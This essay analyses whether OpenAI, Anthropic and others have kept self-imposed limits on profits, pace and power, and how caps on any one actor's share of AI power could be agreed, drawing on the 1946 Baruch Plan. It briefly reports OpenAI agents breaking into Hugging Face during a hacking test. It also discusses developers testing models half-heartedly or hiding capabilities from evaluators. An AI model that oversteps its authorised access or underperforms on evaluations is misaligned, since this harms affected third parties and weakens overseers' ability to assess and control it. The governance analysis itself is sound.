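OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a company that could accept investment but limited what investors could earn. OpenAI (2019) announced that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and that it expected lower limits for later ones. Any returns above these limits would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and was responsible for enforcing the limits. Directors with a financial stake could not vote on payouts to investors.

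OpenAI warned in the same announcement that it might change the arrangement "as the world changes". It also negotiated each investor's limit separately. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on an online forum, cites press reports from 2023 that the limits would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment would reach 200 times in about four years and 1,000 times in about 13. An investor whose stake grew by 20% a year would get no closer to the limit.

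In May 2025 OpenAI said it would abolish its caps on investors' returns. In a letter to employees (OpenAI, 2025), chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". He expected OpenAI to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps trillions. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought easier access to capital would help the company make acquisitions.

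Altman's argument is weaker for early investors than for later ones. If no company is going to dominate, few early investors will ever earn 100 times their money, and a limit they never reach costs them nothing. Those who objected to it presumably saw some chance of reaching it. For later investors, Altman said in 2021, the limit was by then a single-digit multiple. They could have bought shares in a competitor that had no limit, so the restriction put OpenAI at a disadvantage in raising money.

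In exchange, the nonprofit received 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, according to The Fletcher School. The nonprofit became the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Whether it gained or lost from the exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes, because investors' claims had previously been limited.

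| Eventual value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the profit limits | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $100 billion | $156 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Under the new arrangement, the nonprofit does better if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much worse if OpenAI becomes one of the most powerful organisations in the world. OpenAI therefore removed its limit on profits in the case the limit was designed for.

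### What two attorneys general preserved

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, which gave them a say in OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control after talks with both. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation, followed by concessions.

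Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit holds special shares that give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, so its control does not depend on owning most of the stock. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk rules would allow it. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

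Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. The campaign doubts that part-time members with no known staff of their own can supervise the company. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The public does not know whether anyone told the committee.

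The people who would have to enforce these terms are also a weak point. The nonprofit had to appoint a second director who did not also sit on the company's board, and in September 2026 it chose the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, points out that this leaves only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors who are not on the company's board. The other nine would have to hold the company to its mission while also directing it. The nonprofit's board could also give up its special shares after giving California at least 21 days' notice.

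### A promise to help a competitor

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously, and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

OpenAI itself would judge whether a competitor had the right values, took enough care and was close enough to success, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that the company had broken its promise. The promise arguably applies already. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. The top model on Epoch AI's index has typically led for only about seven weeks, so anyone who shares Altman's forecast should give at least one competitor a good chance of reaching AGI within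 two years.

OpenAI has not said publicly whether it sees things that way. Its new principles, published in April 2026, leave out the promise (Euronews, 2026). That same month Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the only solution was "for no one to have the ring". The original charter was still on the company's website in August, and the memorandum with California requires the company to publish it. It is less clear whether the company must also act on the charter, but the memorandum describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission, which would give California an argument in court that it must.

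The race might become safer if OpenAI kept its promise and let a competitor that was already ahead use its chips and engineers. But power would not be spread more evenly, because the winner would have a larger lead over everyone else.

OpenAI made another promise about AGI in its agreement with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The programmer Simon Willison traced the clause's history in a blog post and concluded that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026 (Willison, 2026). The two companies could end it by agreement, and anyone else who might have benefited from it was not a party to the contract.

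### Anthropic's trust and its pledge to pause

Anthropic tried to protect its mission with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and gained the right to choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. This is harder than winning an ordinary board vote, but it leaves the decision with the people who would profit from removing the trustees. Because the trustees act by choosing directors, they can also do little to protect a particular promise that those directors decide to drop.

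Anthropic's best-known promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it released in September 2023 and calls the first policy of its kind. Under early versions, Anthropic would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but nobody outside the company could enforce this. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Under that version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

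The new promise is easier to believe than the old one because it no longer commits Anthropic to hold back while its rivals race. But Anthropic decides what counts as a significant lead. If seven weeks is not enough, the company may rarely have one, and the policy would then allow it to continue in the close races that Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has come under similar strain. The company promised to review it at least once a year and to add safeguards before any model reached a "critical" level of danger. According to Not For Private Gain, when OpenAI classified Astra, its newest model, as critical in cyber operations, it had not updated the framework since April 2025. OpenAI paused some training and testing as Astra approached that level, but it had to work out the safeguards as it went along. It restarted its largest training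 run on 28 August and has said it will revise the framework.

### What developers have done since September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for a slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Employees made their own appeal in a non-binding letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

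Evaluators who work inside a company could see models long before release, which would make a secret breakaway harder. But they would have little power to stop one. Unless a contract or law protected them, the company could limit what they saw and published, or ask them to leave.

Amodei announced more concrete steps on 30 November, including that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to work such as alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic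 has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

The delay is nearly as long as a typical lead, so it could make Anthropic miss one period in the lead. It began when an Anthropic model led Epoch AI's index, which is consistent with a company that slows down only when its position allows it. Amodei wants other developers to do the same, but Anthropic can end the delay at any time.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits come closer to a cap than anything else a developer has suggested, but they would apply to the AI and not to the company that owns it. Altman and Brockman rely partly on competition between companies to prevent a concentration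 of power.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House accord of 29 September. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in outside auditors to check it again. A committee of independent directors will then review the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Desai, who heads an auditing firm that sells such services, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the auditors.

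A voluntary accord can still gain some force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court deciding whether a developer was careless might then compare its precautions with those in the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time of signing that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding rules. A federal task force has until early February 2027 to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

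### Why a developer might ask for a law

A developer can lose by promising to take a precaution alone but gain from a law that requires it, because the law also binds competitors. Suppose a precaution would cost a developer 4 points of market value if it acted alone, since customers would move to faster competitors, but only 1 point if every developer had to take it. Suppose also that the lower risk of an accident is worth half a point to the developer if it acts alone and 2 points if everyone acts. The developer would lose 3.5 points by acting alone and gain 1 point under a law. It can therefore sincerely want a law requiring a precaution that it refuses to take by itself.

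A law also stays in force when a company changes its chief executive, so it helps with the type shift problem. But a company can spend more on changing the law as it grows, so the power shift problem remains.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei asked for binding rules modelled on aviation regulation. Outside experts would have to test every model above a certain size for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei wants the law to limit this power to those four risks and to protect companies from political favouritism. The order that switched off two of Anthropic's models that same month shows how much a developer could lose if the government can act without such conditions.

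Anthropic supported state transparency laws, including SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, which also provides for audits. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes a company's promises legally binding, which gives it a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which commits the company to stopping development at the critical level and working with outside testers. Under the newer framework, OpenAI only "may" seek outside input, and most of the rules apply to models it has released, not those it uses internally.

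OpenAI kept the older framework, and a company has good reason to be cautious about making promises it can be penalized for breaking. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company the law treats as large. That may be enough to make a developer publish its plans, but it is unlikely to make one give up a lead.

### Whether established companies want to keep newcomers out

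Critics argue that large developers ask for regulation because it protects them from smaller competitors. Rules cost money to follow, and large companies can absorb the cost more easily. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.05% for one that earns $20 billion. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat".

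Amodei replies that Anthropic has tried to spare smaller companies. An article in Lawfare quotes him on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups dispute that the threshold frees them from the extra burden. A young company that plans to grow past it will also have to prepare for the rules in advance.

Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI, but he and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes rules which would "unduly constrain or delay" American AI development and is trying to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI said the gift was personal. One of the candidates the group supports wants a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. The donation is unlikely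 to be an attempt to keep out startups through heavy rules, but it would fit a preference for a single, lighter federal law over many state ones.

A leading developer may support testing rules out of caution, to protect itself from newcomers, or for both reasons, so its support doesn't show its motive. Support for a cap on any one company's share of power would be better evidence of caution. The cap would restrict the largest company first and leave newcomers alone, so a developer that only wanted protection from newcomers would never propose it. No leading developer is known to have asked for one. Critics who suspect self-interest would expect this, but a sincere developer might also stay silent if it doubted that foreign rivals would accept the same limit.

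### Which limits lasted

These measures limit a developer's profits, pace or conduct, but not its share of power. In the two-actor example, a company could comply with all of them while its share rose from 60 points to 90. They are therefore evidence about whether a developer keeps promises that require it to give up much less than a cap would.

| Limit | Who could drop it | State at the end of 2026 |
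|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limit on profits | OpenAI and its investors, if the attorneys general did not object | Dropped after about six years |
| End of Microsoft's rights once AGI arrives | OpenAI and Microsoft | Dropped after almost seven years |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic | Weakened after less than two and a half years |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor | OpenAI, in practice | Still published, but untested |
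| Anthropic's trust | A large majority of shareholders | In force |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | The nonprofit's board, after notice to California | In force |
| Safety committee's power to halt releases | OpenAI, with California's consent | In force and used twice |
| White House accord | Each company that signed | Too recent to judge |

Promises held up worst when keeping them became a burden and the company could drop them alone or with partners who also gained. The profit limits made it harder to raise money, and the pledge to pause would have let competitors get ahead. OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor formally remains, probably because it is too vague to burden the company. A company's managers cannot drop any of the substantive limits still in force without someone else's agreement, and OpenAI's are also backed by a public official and a court.

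Eight limits, most of them at two companies, are too few to prove that outside enforcement is why some held. The companies may have kept those limits because they had less to lose by keeping them. Delaying two releases is a small sacrifice compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI hoped to raise without a limit on profits. A harder test will come if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner, because new shareholders may want a board that answers to them.

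California's influence over OpenAI also depended on timing. In 2025 OpenAI accepted terms it had not offered at first, because it wanted to complete its restructuring and the attorney general could have obstructed it. Once he agreed not to object, he could no longer hold up the deal. He still has his general authority over charities and the terms he secured in the agreement.

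## When a cap has to be agreed

California could bargain with OpenAI only while the company still needed the state's consent. A leader in AI will also be open to a cap only during a limited period, and the means of enforcing one may not exist until that period has ended.

### Four conditions that change at different speeds

A leading developer or state has reason to accept a cap while it doubts that it will win and while it needs other people's chips, money and skills. Both reasons weaken as AI advances. Meanwhile, the tools that could enforce a cap improve, and more people become alarmed enough to demand one.

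| Condition | While several actors compete | When AI does most AI research | Once one actor is far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about who will win | High among companies, lower between the United States and China | Falling | Gone |
| Leader's need for others | High | Falling, with chips probably last | Low |
| Tools that could enforce a cap | Mostly untested | Improving | Perhaps good, but only if the leader has let others install them |
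| Public and official alarm | Growing | High | High, with little power to act on it |

Nobody can put dates on these changes, but their order matters. The next table uses imaginary dates, counted in years from today.

| Case | Governments become alarmed enough to sign | Leader's reasons to sign run out | Tools are ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Year 4 | Year 10 | Year 6 | The tools arrive before the leader wants to leave |
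| Fast progress | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 6 | The cap rests on the leader's word for three years |
| Fast progress, early work on tools | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3 | The cap can hold |
| Late alarm | Year 8 | Year 7 | Year 6 | The leader never signs |

The tools to enforce a cap don't have to be ready when it is signed, because the leader's need for others can restrain it for a while. But a rival can foresee a three-year gap in enforcement and will offer the leader less for signing. Chips that enforce limits could take several years to develop, so work on them would have to start before anyone had agreed on a cap.

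Some tools for enforcing a deal can't be set up early because they depend on advanced AI. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could jointly build a military force strong enough to deter either of them from breaking a deal, controlled by AI systems that both had designed and checked. A joint force of humans has never been feasible, because whoever captured it would win everything. AI control might solve that problem, but the progress needed to make such systems trustworthy could also decide which country was ahead.

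Alarm can also come early and then pass, as it did after the Second World War.

### The offer of 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to weapons and would inspect and license the rest. His plan adapted an earlier American report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write.

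Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* why the radical idea of putting atomic weapons under international control got so far. Atomic bombs had just destroyed two cities, and many people expected the next war to destroy many more. The public had lost faith in ordinary diplomacy, and scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order of steps.

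| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | A treaty creates the authority, which surveys the world's uranium and thorium | A treaty bans atomic weapons |
| Next | The authority takes control of dangerous work, with punishments in place | States destroy all existing bombs within three months |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over its know-how | Committees under the Security Council oversee compliance and the exchange of information |
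| Punishment | No country can veto it | Each state punishes violations under its own laws, and the veto still applies |

Baruch's speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) gives no dates for the American steps and leaves the treaty to set the stages. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its atomic progress and of its uranium supplies. The plan asked it to reveal this information before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have collected the information and then walked away. The information could also have helped the United States choose bombing targets.

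The order of steps the Soviets proposed was just as one-sided. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months and then relied on committees that Moscow could block. According to the US Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI), Washington wanted to keep its bombs until controls were adequate because it was rapidly demobilising its army and saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe.

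A simple exchange shows why both sides wanted to go second. Suppose each side would lose 10 by conceding but give the other side a gain of 30. If both concede, each gains 20. But the side that goes second can take the 30 and give nothing, which leaves the first side 10 worse off. So neither will go first without some guarantee.

The commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked them.

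### Why the plan failed

The order of steps is only one explanation. Another is that Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever the terms. He started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's cables to show that he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946, but adds that this doesn't mean he thought an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb project, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Stalin's refusal may therefore have rested partly on the same distrust that made the order of steps hard to settle.

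A third explanation puts more weight on the Americans. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage and expected to keep their monopoly for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, doubted that the Soviet Union could exploit its low-grade uranium quickly. Baruch would accept a deal only if it required no substantial American compromise. He also spent much of his effort trying to abolish the Security Council veto. Critics such as Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, thought this was pointless because if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it however the Council voted.

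Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran made all of this worse. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. They list other changes that might have, including Stalin dying in 1945 and an equal balance of forces.

A leader can miss its chance to agree to a cap because it overestimates how long its lead will last. In 1946, public alarm about nuclear weapons was high, but the tools for a cap were poor and the United States was wrongly confident in its lead. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science officials, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Had the government believed them, it would have had more reason to trade a short monopoly for a limit on its rival.

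As the US nuclear monopoly was ending, some Americans proposed using force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted Washington to give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan, and to bomb its atomic sites if it refused. The government did neither, and the number of nuclear weapons in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

The United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their weapons in 1972, when each could destroy the other and neither had much to gain from more warheads. Waiting for a similar stalemate in AI would be riskier. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much to a state's power once it can be sure of retaliating, whereas there is no obvious point at which better AI would stop doing so.

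### A cap that waits for a trigger

Negotiators could agree on a cap now but have it take effect only when AI reaches a defined level. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop such "if-then commitments" for AI safety, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose AI model has a certain dangerous capability must have certain protections in place or delay its work. The capability that triggers this duty is called a tripwire.

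Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire is a model that could guide someone with a college education through making a weapon of mass destruction, given perhaps $50,000 and six months, with more than about a one-in-ten chance of success. A developer whose model can do this must make sure that users cannot get this help and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model. If the developer can't do both, it should not release the model or even store it.

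A cap could take the same form. For example, if any actor's AI could do most AI research, no actor would be allowed more than 75% of all power. People who disagree about whether AI will ever get that far could all sign. In the two-actor example, a leader that saw only a 20% chance of the trigger being reached would expect to give up 3 points on average instead of 15. It could still gain calmer rivals and more willing partners immediately.

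A trigger can fail if AI passes it quickly. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests show the trigger is near. If a measure of AI ability doubles every four months and governments need a year to install inspectors and equipment, they would have to start when the measure is at an eighth of the critical level. If AI began speeding up its own development and the measure doubled every month, they would have to start at about one four-thousandth of that level, which existing systems might already have passed.

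The other danger is that a leader will hide what its models can do. A leader that stands to lose 15 points when the trigger is reached has a reason to test its models half-heartedly or keep the best one away from testers. Even with thorough testing, Karnofsky thinks testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, because a model may do much better with different prompts, more training or extra tools.

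The cap could instead take effect unless outside testers found that the leader was still well short of the trigger. Doubtful results would then bring the cap into force, but this would not reveal a model that the testers never saw. A fixed date would be impossible to hide, though it might be years too early or too late.

Karnofsky also allows early, voluntary commitments to include an escape clause, which frees a developer if someone outside the agreement is close to building a more capable model. A similar clause in a cap would reassure a leader that feared being the only one bound. It would also give the leader an excuse to leave, unless someone else judged how close the outsider was.

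### A cap that tightens in small steps

Smaller steps can solve the problem of who goes first. In the simple exchange, each side could divide its concession into many parts, each taking 1 from the side that makes it and giving 3 to the other. A side that held back one part would keep 1, but the other side would then stop cooperating, and the first would lose a net gain of 2 in every later round. If neither side knows which round will be the last, each does better by cooperating as long as the chance of another round is high enough. The table shows how high that chance must be.

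| How one side cheats | Chance of another round needed to make cheating unprofitable |
|---|---|
| It holds back one part and the other side notices at once | 33% |
| It holds back every part and the other side notices after five rounds | 80% |
| It holds back every part and the other side notices after ten rounds | 90% |
| It makes one secret breakthrough worth 20, which ends the exchange | 91% |

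If both sides knew which round of the exchange would be the last, each would hold back in that round. Neither would then have anything to lose by holding back in the round before, and the same would be true of each earlier round, back to the first.

Forethought applies this reasoning to the United States and China, which would grow in proportion and each retaliate against small violations by the other. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped meet the second condition by limiting defences, so that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could attack the other without fear of retaliation.

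A cap could begin at 95% and fall to 75%, five points at a time. Before each cut, the rival would make a concession of its own, such as opening another group of data centres to inspectors. The Baruch Plan also had stages, but they were uneven, because the Soviet Union would have given up information it could never take back before the United States gave up its bombs.

A sudden or hidden jump in AI would break such a scheme, as the last three rows of the table suggest. Even if no one cheats, a leader that expects to stop needing its rival soon will see little chance that future rounds will matter to it. The parties must therefore finish the small steps while the leader still needs others.

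Forethought also considers a deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years and is renegotiated near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But a side that had become stronger by the time of renegotiation would demand better terms, and both sides might race to strengthen their positions as the date approached.

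### What an early deal could get wrong

These difficulties favour signing early, but early signers know less about what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with inflation, had no experience of shares and sold their vouchers almost at once for very little. A small group of insiders became extremely rich.

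Experts can make similar mistakes. The American report behind the Baruch Plan relied on "denatured" uranium, which states could supposedly use in power plants but not in bombs. The idea was technically wrong, and a treaty based on it in 1946 might have spread nuclear material around the world.

The people who sign may also represent few of those affected. Truman let Baruch make policy largely because Congress would accept him, and Baruch chose as advisers friends who knew little about atomic matters. Stalin decided the Soviet position almost alone. A cap agreed between the United States and China might divide power for generations without any other country's consent.

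Some terms could not be corrected later. Forethought notes that a person who signs away future wealth may be unable to earn it back once AI does most of the work. A country that gave up its chip industry could be in the same position.

But having no cap could also have permanent results if one actor took everything. Forethought argues that even two independent systems would allow comparison, competition and trade between people with different values. A simple ceiling on power keeps a second actor strong enough to demand changes. The case against early agreement therefore applies more strongly to a detailed division of future wealth than to a ceiling.

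### Whether a deal that can be voided still binds

Forethought proposes several safeguards for early deals, mostly with individuals in mind. People would have to show that they understood a deal before making it. Nobody could stake more than a fixed share of their future resources, perhaps 10%. Limits on how the winners used their resources could rule out harms such as building weapons. An impartial judge, possibly an AI model chosen in advance, could void a deal that was clearly misconceived given what the parties could have known when they made it.

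Some of these safeguards would be hard to apply to a cap. A government can't sit a test, though its legislature could study and debate the terms in public before approving them. A 10% limit on stakes would allow a leader expecting 90 points to give up only 9, so the cap could be no lower than 81 and the rival would get 19 points instead of 25. If the rival would attack unless the leader stayed below two thirds of all power, this limit would rule out any cap low enough to prevent the war.

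Voiding raises a more basic problem, because a leader that has pulled ahead will want to claim that it misjudged the cap when it signed. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, but Forethought wants broader grounds for voiding early deals. Regretting a cap that turned out to be unnecessary insurance is not a mistake in Forethought's sense, but a judge might struggle to tell the two apart.

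An occasional error would not make the deal worthless to the rival. If the judge wrongly freed the leader from the cap one time in five, the rival would expect 22 points instead of 25, still far more than the 10 it would have without a cap. Repeated appeals would do more damage. If the leader could appeal every year with a 5% chance of success, it would have a 40% chance of escaping the cap within ten years, and the rival could expect only 19 points.

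The rule for what happens after a deal is voided matters even more. In the two-actor example, there are at least three possibilities.

| After the deal is voided | Leader | Rival | Who gains from voiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit applies | 90 | 10 | The leader |
| Both return to their shares at signing | 60 | 40 | The rival |
| The cap stays until both accept a new one | 75 | 25 | Neither |

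The first rule binds the leader only as firmly as the judge is reliable. The second gives the rival a reason to complain about a sound deal, and the leader would probably refuse to hand back 15 points. The third keeps the leader bound, but a side that made a real mistake would need the other's permission to correct it.

A cooling-off period could remove some of this difficulty. Either side might be free to leave during the first two years, while the outcome was still in doubt and the leader still needed others. After that, it would need the other's agreement. But evidence that the cap was badly designed might not appear until AI had become much more powerful, after the right to leave freely had expired.
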